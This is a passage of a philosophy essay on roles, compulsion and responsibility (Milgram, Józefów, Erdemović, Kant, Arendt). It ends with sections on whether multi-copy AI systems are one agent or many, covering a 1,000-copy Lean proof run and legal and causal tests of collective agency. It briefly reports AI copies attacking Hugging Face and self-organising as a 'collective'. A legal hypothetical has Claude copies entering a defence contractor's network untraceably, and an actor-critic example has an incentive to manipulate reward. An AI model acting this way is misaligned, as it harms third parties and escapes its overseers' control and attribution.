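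Milgram's volunteers seem to have been single agents by this test. They heard the experimenter tell them to go on and the learner beg them to stop, and they couldn't leave either demand for someone else to deal with. Their sweating and nervous laughter make sense if each man had to deal with both. Rovane could fairly reply that the people in that laboratory weren't deliberating together, so the experiment doesn't test her view, and neither do Caspar's and Cohn's. A better test would use a committee like the one at Columbia. After the meeting, the experimenter could show the members that two of their decisions conflicted and see whether they revised their own opinions or only the committee's.

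These experiments count against the idea that a role simply takes people over. Milgram's volunteers went on noticing the learner, arguing and trying to help him, and most of them eventually refused. Caspar's results suggest a milder effect, which the loan officer may well experience. Turning down the baker under the two-year rule may feel less like her own doing than turning down her brother would. If so, we learn something about what it is like to work at a bank, but not whether she is one agent or two, since she could have the same feeling either way.

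## Whether taking part is voluntary or compulsory

Milgram's volunteers had answered an advertisement and could have walked out of the laboratory, whereas a conscript never applied to join the army, and the military police will come after him if he goes home. A role may do more to someone's individuality when she has no choice about filling it, although "choice" can mean several different freedoms, and people often have some of them without the others.

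### Four freedoms

A person with a role may or may not be free to do each of these things:

- take the role or turn it down
- leave it later
- refuse a particular order and keep the role
- use discretion in carrying it out

The table compares a conscript, an employee with no savings and a volunteer at a food bank.

| | Conscript | Employee with no savings | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the role | No choice, unless the law allows conscientious objection | Can turn down this job, but needs one soon | Free |
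| Leaving | A crime | Legal, but she can't then pay the rent | Free, apart from some embarrassment |
| Refusing an order and staying | Only if the order is unlawful | Risks dismissal | Usually possible, since the food bank needs her |
| Using discretion | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |

The last row is the same for all three because how much discretion someone has in a role depends little on how they came to have it. An army may conscript a surgeon and then let him decide how to operate, while the volunteer packs whatever is on the list.

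Discretion also has limits. The philosopher Hamish Russell compares three views of how a role affects a person's reasons. The role might only add reasons, which she weighs against all her others. It might come with a separate moral code that excludes everything else. Or it might work as a filter, narrowing the range of considerations she bases her decision on. Russell prefers this third view, and it describes the loan officer quite well. When she has to judge the aunt's accounts, she may ask whether the shop's customers will stay, but not whether she likes the baker's politics.

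The employee with no savings is the hardest of the three to describe. She can resign today without being arrested. When she says she has no choice, she means that every alternative is much worse. That may be an excellent reason to stay, but she has still weighed it.

### Roles that nobody chose

In *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, takes its content from what the role is for, and gets its force from the role. These roles include jobs, such as driving a bus, and places in a family or a state, such as being a sister or a citizen. Collins reports in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* that Hardimon regards roles in civil society as essentially voluntary and roles in the family and the state as essentially not.

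According to what Hardimon calls the standard view, people acquire the obligations of a job by signing up for it, and it is very doubtful that unchosen roles create any obligations. He thinks this view distorts morality. Nobody signs up to be a sister, yet few people believe that a woman owes her brother nothing until she has promised him something. Hardimon suggests that an unchosen role can bind people if they would accept it after stepping back and asking whether anyone ought to fill it. The role of sister probably passes this test, unlike the role of slave. He also thinks the standard view overlooks the importance of people coming to identify with their jobs. A nurse who identifies with nursing treats a patient's pain as a reason to act, without first checking whether her contract requires it.

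In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, Simmons (2000) defends a revised version of the standard view, which he says is standard because it is true. He had argued in an earlier book that the fact that an institution assigns a duty to a position is morally neutral. A bank can write anything in its handbook, so if the loan officer ought to do what the handbook requires, the reason must come from outside it. The obvious reason is that she agreed to. A sister may also have outside reasons, such as that her brother needs her or that he looked after her when she was ill.

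A woman who discovers at fifty that she has a brother on another continent has been his sister all along, but she seems to owe him much less than she would owe a brother she grew up with. The role is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, as Simmons would expect. Hardimon's own test also seems to support Simmons, because a person who asks whether anyone ought to fill a role needs a standard from outside the role. Hardimon is right, though, that outside reasons are often vague. Gratitude may be a reason for a woman to help her ageing father without settling whether she or her brother should take him to the dentist, and families have roles partly to settle such things.

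Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, doubts that one explanation covers every role. She describes women in many Indigenous communities in North America who are born into the role of water-keeper, which obliges them to collect and purify the community's water and to bear and raise the next generation. Such a role limits what a woman can become, and she often can't leave it without great personal loss. Moreau says that being bound in this way can be a profound gift but also a heavy burden, and that philosophers overlook the burden when they take friendship as their model, since friends can largely decide for themselves what they owe each other.

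For Moreau, an obligation is genuinely moral only if binding someone to it respects the value of everybody's life, including that person's own. She admits that she isn't sure how to state this condition so that it rules out oppressive roles without ruling out every real sacrifice. The problem is difficult, but not because the water-keeper is an individual. We worry about her burden because a particular woman has to carry it, and she might have wanted a different life.

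### A way out that only some can use

People who are each free to leave may not all be free to leave together. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, discussing the Marxist claim that workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour, imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key on the floor. Anyone who picks it up can, with some effort, open the door and go, but the door will let only one person out. Suppose nobody tries. Each of the ten is then free to leave, because nothing would stop him if he picked up the key, but he has this freedom only as long as the others don't use theirs.

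Cohen thought that workers were in a similar position. In Britain, immigrants who arrived with almost nothing had opened small shops, so there were ways out of the working class. The philosopher George Brenkert challenged the argument, and Cohen defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985). He argued that there are more ways out than workers trying to use them, so each worker is free to leave.

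The number of ways out doesn't quite establish that each person is free to leave. If opening a shop takes sixteen hours a day, a man who spends his evenings looking after his mother can't do it, however many empty shops there are. But each member of a group can still be free to leave even though they can't all leave. Suppose twelve loan officers dislike the two-year rule, and a rival bank with a better rule has one vacancy. Any of them can apply, so none of them had to stay, although they couldn't all have gone.

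In Cohen's room, as in Pettit's table of the three workers, something is true of the group and false of every member. But the people in the room have no common aims and no way of making decisions, so nobody would call them a group agent. A group can therefore have a property that none of its members has without being an agent, which gives Ludwig some support.

### Orders that people accept without thinking

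On an ordinary day, most employees aren't thinking about leaving, and they don't examine most of their instructions. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, used the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders a person will accept without consciously questioning them. A soldier who has joined an army that moves its men around a region doesn't much mind which town he is sent to, but an order to shoot his sergeant would fall well outside his zone.

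Barnard thought that authority depends on the person who receives the order. She will accept an order as authoritative only if she understands it, is able to carry it out, and believes it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and compatible with her personal interests as a whole. She has a "zone of indifference", the range of orders she will accept without question. The more the benefits of belonging exceed the burdens, the wider this zone is, so someone who finds the job barely worthwhile will accept few orders without question.

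Barnard's account explains well why the loan officer doesn't agonise over every form, but it makes authority in organisations sound gentler than it is. If two officers earn the same salary and only one has a rich husband, the other will probably accept a much wider range of orders because she would lose far more by leaving, even though the bank treats them identically. In Barnard's terms she gets more out of belonging, but it is just as accurate to say she is more afraid of losing her job.

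Dubnick and Justice (2014) say in *Barnard's Regret* that Barnard himself, nearly two decades after his book, came to think that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations better than executive authority. They suggest replacing self-interested indifference with ethical acceptance, so that people go along with what the organisation needs because they find it ethically acceptable, not because they don't care. This would matter for someone like MacIntyre's railwayman, J, for whom an order to schedule a transport to an extermination camp fell well within the zone of indifference.

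### When staying quiet counts as agreeing

Pettit's account requires members to endorse what their group does, but most members of most groups never vote on most things. He argues that this is unavoidable, because if members had to vote on every procedure, they would first have to vote on how to hold that vote, and so on without end. They must follow some procedures just because that is how the group does things. He therefore counts members as endorsing what the group does if they could leave or object but don't, provided that everyone knows they have that power.

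This seems right for a chess club but is much less convincing when people would lose a lot by leaving. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made this point in 1748 against people who thought that anyone who stays in a country has consented to its government. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to the captain's rule by staying on a ship, though someone carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left.

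A conscript is like the man on Hume's ship, who cannot leave without drowning. An employee with no savings may be able to leave, but we can't infer much about her opinion of her employer from the fact that she stays. Pettit does say that natural persons control whether they enter or leave most of the groups they belong to, so he could accept that silence means less in the others. He could also point out that a power to object may be worth having even where leaving is impossible, since a conscript can sometimes complain about his officer.

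Shareholders raise the opposite difficulty. A man can sell his shares in the bank in two minutes, so he is as free to leave as anyone. But if he has never heard of the two-year rule, it is odd to say that he endorses it by keeping his shares. Pettit requires people to know that they could leave. Presumably they also need to know about something before their silence can count as agreement with it.

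### Obeying and arguing

Someone who can neither leave nor refuse may still be free to say what she thinks. Kant argued in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) that this is the freedom that matters most for human progress. He defined enlightenment as growing out of an immaturity that people bring on themselves by being too lazy or timid to think without a guide.

Kant distinguishes between private and public uses of reason, but he uses the terms in nearly the opposite way to a modern reader. A person uses her reason privately when she thinks as the holder of a post, and publicly when she writes as a scholar for everyone who reads. Kant says governments may restrict private use quite narrowly, but public use must always be free. By this test, the prosecutor Ceballos was using his reason privately when he wrote the memo about the search warrant, although he wrote it as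 a public employee.

In Kant's examples, an officer on duty must not argue aloud about whether an order is sensible, but he may publish an article about the army's failings. A citizen must pay his taxes but may write that they are unjust. A clergyman must teach his congregation the church's creed, because the church took him on for that purpose, and he can do so honestly by saying that this is what the church teaches. He may also explain in print what is wrong with the creed.

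Kant says that many public affairs need "a certain mechanism", in which some people behave passively so that the government can direct them towards a common end. But someone who is part of the machine can also consider himself a member of the whole commonwealth, and even of a world society. For Kant, the officer is the same man when he obeys orders and when he publishes an article about failings in the service, and the article is valuable partly because he has seen those failings for himself.

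Kant sets two limits. If the clergyman came to believe that the creed contradicted the essence of religion, he could not hold his office in good conscience and would have to resign. A synod also can't make its clergy swear to keep a creed unchanged for ever, because no generation may prevent later ones from correcting its mistakes. Kant calls such an agreement null and void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirm it.

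Kant mentions resignation only for the clergyman, and his view is hardest to accept in the officer's case. An unjust tax can be refunded if the taxpayer later wins the argument, but an officer who burns a village on orders cannot undo the harm by publishing an objection afterwards. Modern armies allow an exception to obedience in such cases. In 1954 an MP asked the British war minister what an ordinary soldier should do if he thought an order was illegal. The minister answered, in UK Parliament's *orders to soldiers obeyance*, that a soldier may refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Otherwise, if the order requires immediate action, he should obey and complain afterwards.

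Collins thinks people can often object from inside their roles, without stepping outside them to write as scholars. She distinguishes a role's fundamental demands from those an organisation imposes on it. Suppose a financial adviser can pass her probation only by putting clients into risky investments that don't suit them. Although her role and morality seem to conflict, Collins argues that the role, properly understood, may itself require her to do what she can to change the demand, perhaps by pressing for reform within the firm or going to the newspapers.

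She also explains why people so rarely do this. In an organisation of more than 150 people, nobody can know what everyone else is doing, and it is often reasonable to trust that the organisation is more or less decent. That trust stops being reasonable when there is evidence against it. A public inquiry found that Australia's largest banks had charged fees to customers who were dead, and an employee who came across those fees could no longer rely on the system. The loan officer has less at stake, but she could tell the credit committee that its rule excludes sound shops, which seems to be part of doing her job well.

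### Józefów

Many people who took part in terrible things have said that they had to. This claim is usually hard to check, because nobody offered them a way out and we can only guess what would have happened if they had looked for one. It is easier to check in the case of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, where someone offered the participants a way out.

Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted of about 500 men, most of them conscripts and many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what they did in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements they gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. Early on 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. He was visibly upset, and some of the men remembered him crying. He told them to send the men of working age to a labour camp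 and shoot the women, the children and the old. Then he said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it could step forward.

One man came forward. His captain began to shout at him, but Trapp cut the captain off, and ten or twelve others then joined him. They handed in their rifles and waited for other duties. A lieutenant had refused the night before, and Trapp had put him in charge of escorting the workers. During the day more men got out of the shooting by asking for other jobs, hiding or wandering off. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped, and that at least 80 per cent continued. By the evening the men had killed about 1,500 people.

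The men could not decline conscription or resign that morning. But they could refuse this order and stay in the battalion, and those who did faced little punishment. Browning notes that in decades of trials, no defendant or defence lawyer documented a single case in which a German suffered the supposedly inevitable dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. In a 1988 article, the historian David Kitterman examined 85 documented refusals and found that none of the refusers had lost his life for it and more than half had suffered no bad consequences.

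Courts have sometimes excused men who took part because they wrongly believed they would be shot for refusing. That excuse is hard to accept at Józefów after Trapp's speech, though a young policeman might have thought that the offer to the older men didn't include him, and some said they hadn't taken it in. Our evidence also comes from statements the men made to prosecutors twenty years later, when they had every reason to understate how much choice they had had.

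Cohen's locked room suggests another defence. If all 500 had stepped forward, Trapp might have withdrawn the offer, so perhaps each man was free to refuse only because so few did. That may be true, but it doesn't help the men who stayed in line, because only a dozen had stepped forward and more plainly could have.

Refusing still had consequences. Men who stepped out left the shooting to their comrades and risked their contempt, and many said they were too weak for the work, which avoided implying that the others were doing wrong. The lieutenant later said that refusing had been easier for him because he owned a business in Hamburg and didn't need a career in the police. Unlike the employee with no savings, he had another way to earn a living. Historians disagree about why the others continued. Browning stresses conformity and deference, while Daniel Goldhagen argued in 1996 that the men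 killed because they hated Jews and thought it right. Both accounts explain the men's actions by what they themselves cared about.

People also had a choice in places other than Józefów. *Ordinary Soldiers* (2016), a study written for military professionals, looks at three German army commanders who received the same illegal order to kill civilians in the same area in October 1941. One had the killing done without delay, one asked for the order in writing and then passed the job to a subordinate, and one refused. If their role had determined their actions, all three should have done the same thing.

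### The question for a cog

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, described himself as a cog in a machine, as did many other defendants. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on Eichmann's trial, accepted in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) that this is a fair way for a political scientist to describe a bureaucracy, since anyone in it can be replaced without much changing how it runs. But a court tries one person. If the defendant says he was only a cog, she wrote, the judge should ask why he became one or remained one.

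Arendt's question is about whether a person was free to join and free to leave, and some people have a good answer to it. A conscript can say that he became a cog because the police forced him to. Most of Eichmann's colleagues could not say anything similar. Arendt also disliked the word "obedience" for what adults do in politics. She thought that a child obeys, but that an adult who does what a government tells him is supporting it, and that no leader could do much without such support.

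This reasoning is a little too simple. It implies that a man who carries bricks for a regime because guards will beat him otherwise also supports it, and "support" then means much less. Arendt allowed for people whom the authorities would have killed for refusing, but she thought that many could have withdrawn quietly without risking their lives.

In her view, those who did withdraw had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, and decided that they would rather not spend their lives with a murderer. She did not think they were the people with the firmest moral rules, since others had exchanged one set of rules for another almost overnight. Their reasoning assumes that a person does not become someone else when acting in a role. A man who worries about living with himself after a shooting expects to still be the man who did it, even if he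 has left the police.

International law has a test that resembles Arendt's question. The Nuremberg tribunal held that the test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible", not simply whether someone had an order. In 1950 the International Law Commission made this the fourth of its Nuremberg Principles, under which a person who acted on the orders of a government or a superior is still responsible if a moral choice was in fact possible.

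The principle is easy to apply to Józefów, but it is less clear what it implies about someone who will be shot if he refuses. He could still refuse and die. If that counts as a possible moral choice, the condition hardly ever excuses anyone. If it doesn't, we need to know how bad an alternative has to be before it stops counting.

### A man with no good alternative

Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995 his unit went to a farm near Pilica, where buses were bringing Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. His commander told the unit to shoot them. Erdemović said that he refused, and that the others told him he could hand over his rifle and line up with the prisoners if he felt so sorry for them. He had a wife and a baby. He joined in and, by his own estimate, killed about seventy people.

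Erdemović confessed to journalists and then to the Yugoslav tribunal, which first sentenced him to ten years. In October 1997 its Appeals Chamber ruled by three votes to two that duress, meaning a threat that leaves no reasonable way out, could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people. Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah thought that the law should protect the innocent as firmly as possible, and that courts could take account of threats when sentencing. The chamber sent the case back because Erdemović had not properly understood his guilty plea. In 1998 he pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and a new panel accepted that he had acted under duress and gave him five years.

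Judge Antonio Cassese dissented. If Erdemović had kept refusing, the squad would have shot him and then the prisoners anyway, so his death would have saved nobody. Cassese argued that the law should require only what a society can reasonably expect of people, which doesn't include martyrdom. The majority's rule is easier to defend when a refusal might save someone, but Cassese seems to have the better argument when it could not, though a court would need to be very sure that the victims were going to die whatever the defendant did. The 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court is closer to his view, since it allows duress as a defence without excluding killing.

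Later the same day, according to Erdemović, an officer told the squad to go and kill about 500 more men in a hall in Pilica. He said that he would not, some of the others supported him, and this time the refusal succeeded. Other soldiers did the killing. He had no supporters that morning and didn't know that a refusal could succeed, so the episode doesn't show that he could have refused successfully then. It does show that he could still refuse after hours of doing what the squad wanted.

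None of the judges suggested that anyone but Erdemović had fired his rifle. Duress differs in this way from Hobbes's idea that an authorised act belongs to another person. It also differs from an official's immunity, which only stops certain courts from trying her. A defendant who pleads duress admits the act and asks the court to consider what he believed, what he feared and what else he could have done, which are all questions about his own reasoning.

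### Compulsion and being a separate person

Some compulsion leaves a person with nothing to decide. If two men push a third through a shop window, the third man hasn't acted, because the others have used his body as an object. A threat still leaves a person a choice, since it works only on someone who can compare doing what is demanded with what will happen otherwise. Aristotle discusses a similar choice, made by a captain who throws his cargo into the sea during a storm. The captain wouldn't want to do this in fair weather, but he chooses it because he would rather lose the cargo than the ship.

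A conscript may deserve no blame for marching, and a loan officer with no savings may deserve very little for applying a rule she thinks unfair, but both are still separate agents. We excuse them because of what would have happened to them if they had refused. Excusing them only makes sense if they were still individuals when they acted.

Years of compulsion can wear a person down. A prisoner who has followed orders for long enough may stop making plans of his own, and something similar may happen to a woman born into a role that takes up her whole life. The damage in these cases comes from how much of life the role covers and for how long, and choosing the role freely doesn't prevent it. A political activist who joined at eighteen and never wanted to leave may have fewer opinions of her own than a conscript who hates the war and wants to go home.

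On Rovane's account, the activist is also more likely than the draftee to fragment, because people who deliberate as one with a group generally do so willingly. A draftee sweeping the floor did not choose to be there, but he can think about whatever he likes.

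## Whether a machine mind made of many parts is one agent or many

A draftee had a life before the army and expects to have one afterwards, so we can ask what the army does to him as an individual. It is harder to ask this about a member of a team of AI programs, because it may have started running an hour ago to do a single task and may stop when the task is finished. Such a team is a multi-part machine mind, an AI system made of several models or running copies that divide up work and pass messages. By 2026, some of these systems had thousands of parts.

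Engineers call each running copy of a model an "agent", meaning that it can use tools and work through many steps without asking a person what to do next. "Copy" is a safer word, because whether it has aims and judgments of its own is part of the dispute.

### How the copies divide the work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a typical arrangement in the documentation for its programming tool. One copy hands out tasks and combines the results, while the others work separately and can message one another. Each copy has its own context window, which is the text it can process at one time. Information found by one copy therefore reaches another only through a message or a shared file, even when both are copies of the same model.

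The parts can also be different models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic has recommended that its expensive Fable 5 model make a plan and the cheaper Sonnet 5 carry it out. It also recommends a setup where Sonnet 5 does the work and calls Fable 5 for advice about once per task, so the most capable part of a system isn't always in charge.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team. Anthropic gave 1,000 copies of Claude the job of writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The copies received a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results from an earlier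 project. Anthropic made one copy the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It told the lead to split up the work and gave the copies no other guidance on how to organise themselves. They could share their work only through a common store of files and a database.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the run in more detail. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for things like claiming tasks, publishing plans and recording finished work. It divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 helpers. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead then put off 47 that the helpers thought too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, helpers began to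 create subtasks and take them without waiting for the lead.

The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which the standard proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on. One copy had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1 per cent. When almost everything else was done, the lead sent about 750 helpers to work on it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed Lean's check 18 minutes later.

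People did more of the coordinating in September 2026, when OpenAI used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 copies of the AI first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 copies on Navier–Stokes, including some moved from other famous problems. It gave them the Euler result and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help. The copies sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

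The number of copies in such a system is easy to look up, but we can't work out the number of agents from it. A bank also has a definite number of employees, yet Ludwig and Pettit disagree about whether the bank itself counts as an additional agent.

### Which AI did it

Lawyers have a practical reason to count AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a man lets Claude improve his slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on another company's model, a cluster of small models examines his router, and his Alexa joins in. Three months later, the FBI visits him because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and a copy of Claude that nobody can trace authorised one of the connections. Are the eighteen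 Claudes one AI actor or eighteen, and do the small models count separately or as their instruments?

Arbel and colleagues think this question confuses two separate problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's actions to a human who may have to answer for them. "Thick" identity means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. A court needs thin identity to find the right person to sue, and thick identity to influence the AIs directly, since a penalty that falls on the wrong AI won't deter the one that did the harm.

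Thin identity is easy to establish for the Fermat team. Anthropic started all 1,000 copies, so everything they did can be traced to Anthropic, whether they were one agent or a thousand. Thick identity is harder to establish, although the copies' shared goal suggests treating them as one unit, at least for the 28.7 hours the work took.

To make both kinds of identity easier to establish, Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It would work roughly as follows:

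1. Identifiable human beings own the A-corp, which can hold property, make contracts and be sued.
2. The owners give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other AIs.
3. An act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.
4. The A-corp owns the money and computing power that its AIs need to pursue their goals, and a court can take these away.
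5. The managers therefore have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly waste their resources and go out of business.

The first three steps provide thin identity. The last two are meant to provide thick identity, because the A-corps that survive should be the ones that pursue coherent goals.

Hobbes would have recognised the certificate as a commission and approved of making people check it before they deal with a representative. The certificate works well for loans and contracts, which have no effect unless the law recognises them. But an AI doesn't need a certificate to get into a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates, and much would depend on how well those mandates worked.

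The argument about survival is weaker. Human companies also lose money when their managers pursue conflicting goals, yet many last for decades. An AI that cares only about finishing a task by Friday may not mind if a court empties its A-corp's account next year. Even if the proposal worked perfectly, a court could use it to decide which unit to punish, but it wouldn't show that the unit was already one agent. Lord Hoffmann's rules about whose knowledge counts as a company's are useful in the same way.

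### When one agent predicts what many will do

We might instead count agents by which description predicts what happens. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent when a model that replaces the group with a single agent correctly predicts what happens, including what would happen if something changed.

They first define an agent. It has a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a utility function, which scores outcomes. In the main version of their definition, an agent always has the policy that gives it the best score it can expect, given how everything else works:

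- in every context c, the policy s maximises E[U | s, c]

U is the score, E means the expected value, and c covers the behaviour of everything else in the model. If U can be anything, even a stone satisfies the definition, because it gets the best possible score when every outcome scores the same. An agent therefore counts as non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts.

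Then they say when a simple model can stand in for a detailed one:

- for every permitted change y, P(τ(V) | y) = P*(V* | ω(y))

V is what happens in the detailed model and V* is what happens in the simple one. P and P* are the probabilities that the two models give. The function τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and ω does the same for changes. The equation means that we get the same answer whether we make a change in the detailed model and simplify the result, or simplify the change and make it in the simple model. The permitted changes include making no change. On this approach, a group is a collective agent if some simple model passes this test and the part of that model that represents the group fits the definition of an agent.

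The first example is a common design for learning programs, with two parts called the actor and the critic. The actor chooses an action, and the world then gives a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor aims for the highest predicted reward and the critic aims for accurate predictions, so neither aims at the reward itself.

Suppose the actor can turn left for a reward of 3 or right for a reward of 8. The table shows what happens when an engineer raises the reward on the left to 10.

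| | Rewards (left, right) | Critic's predictions | Actor turns | A single reward-seeker would turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 3, 8 | 3, 8 | Right | Right |
| Reward on the left raised | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | Left | Left |
| Same, but with the critic frozen beforehand | 10, 8 | 3, 8 | Right | Left |

In the first two rows, we can ignore the critic and predict the system's behaviour by treating the system as one agent that wants the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simple model passes their test. Because the model leaves out the critic, it doesn't cover the change in the last row, where someone has stopped the critic from learning.

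As in Pettit's discursive dilemma, something is true of the whole system that is true of neither part. The system has an incentive to manipulate the conditions that the reward depends on. Engineers who examined the parts separately to learn what the system might do would miss this incentive.

Whether a group acts as one agent also depends on how its parts work together. In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues divided 1,000 citizens among five countries that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this reduced the error by 88.6 per cent when countries used the median vote, and by 95.0 per cent when they used a more elaborate voting method known as VCG. But when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, treating it as one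 agent made the predictions 9.3 per cent worse. The citizens had the same kinds of preferences in all three cases, so the decision procedure determined how much a country behaved like one agent.

They also prove a result that rules out some collective agents. Roughly, if each part of a group keeps the same policy however everything else works, the group isn't a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model keeps all the details its decision depends on. For instance, a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, even if someone fits a different boiler, so a building full of such thermostats would not together form an agent.

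Nobody has reported applying this test to the Fermat team, but the run gives some idea of what would happen. When the helpers found most of the statements too hard, the lead finished the easy ones first, as a sensible person with a deadline would. Modelling the team as one agent that wanted as many proofs as possible would have predicted this quite well. To be confident, someone would have to repeat the run with changes, perhaps by removing 200 helpers or adding a false statement to the list. They would also have to decide what counted as the copies' policies, because the trained model stayed the same throughout the run while the plans the copies followed changed all the time.

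Ludwig could accept all these results, since he already allows that calling a group an agent is useful. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that successful prediction is all there is to agency. Their criterion can also give more than one count of agents, because a detailed model with a thousand agents and a simple model with one may both be correct.

### Agents inside agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit would accept more than one count of the agents in a system. He is looking for a theory of "hierarchical agency", in which a "superagent" consists of "subagents" that may have subagents of their own, as a company has departments and the departments have staff. His working test is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we can treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict it. Kulveit is interested in cases where it helps at two or more levels.

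Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level. If it models an employee as an agent with beliefs and goals, it should model the company that way too, and not just as a contract or a set of rules. It should also allow the levels to disagree and to have goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Ideally, it would also define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Kulveit doesn't have such a theory yet. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a good deal about conflict but had no common mathematics for it.

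On this approach, the Fermat team could be one agent, the group working on Langlands–Tunnell another, and each of its 750 helpers another. We would no longer have to choose between counting one agent and counting a thousand. But the approach needs some limit on what counts as an agent, or there will be one wherever somebody finds it convenient to talk about one.

A commenter on Kulveit's proposal objects that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter also expects advanced AI systems to have separate components that are not much like agents. This seems right about many components. The Fermat team's database, for example, was essential but had no goals. The objection also seems a good reply to Kulveit's suggestion that a single model might contain one part that cares about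 being helpful and another that cares about avoiding harm, since two tendencies can conflict without either being an agent.

The objection is weaker against the helpers. Working alone, any of them could have taken one of the 60 statements, planned a proof, tried it, noticed a mistake and started again, and a helper doesn't lose that ability when it joins a team. So the case for counting the helpers as agents is much better than the case for counting the parts of a helper.

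Some evidence suggests, however, that copies don't treat one another as agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that models work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with clear requests and clear results. They do worse when they have to deal with each other as long-lived equals with their own goals. A lead that uses its helpers like tools is perhaps one agent with 999 tools, but this describes the beginning of the Fermat run better than the end, when the helpers were making up their own subtasks.

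Training may also change whether a group of models is one agent or many. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside others, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In July 2026, hundreds of copies of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They organised themselves into teams without anyone telling them to, and called themselves a "collective". The way they divided the work is some evidence that they formed a group agent, but their use of the word "collective" is hardly any evidence, since they learned it from people.

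### The Fermat team as an organisation

For a day or so, the Fermat team resembled an organisation. It had roles and rules for accepting work, and a new helper could have taken over an unfinished task by reading the notes. The middle column of the table gives what philosophers say about humans and their groups. They were not discussing this team, so the last column is inference.

| | Their claim about people | What it seems to imply about the Fermat team |
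|---|---|---|
| Ludwig | Only individual people act, and "the bank" is a way of talking about them | There is no group agent; "the team proved it" is about what the copies or Anthropic's staff did |
| French | A company decides when people's acts pass through its chart and its rules | The team is an agent as well, because its rules turn a copy's work into the team's proof |
| Pettit | Some groups are agents, and their members are still whole natural persons | The team may be an agent as well, if it keeps its commitments consistent |
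| Rovane | An agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity | There is one agent, and not much is left over in each helper |
| Rosemont | A person is the sum of her roles | A helper has one role and is very little besides |

French's view is the easiest to apply. A helper could write anything in its own files, but its work became part of the team's proof only when Lean accepted it. French found recognition rules of this kind in companies, though a company's rules are usually more open to dispute.

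*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out a definition by Pettit's co-author, Christian List, that is nearly as easy to satisfy. List says an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The database recorded which statements the team had proved, the list of 60 set out what it was trying to prove, and the helpers acted on both. List thinks that agents can exist in electronic as well as biological and social forms, so applying his definition to the team goes only slightly beyond what he says.

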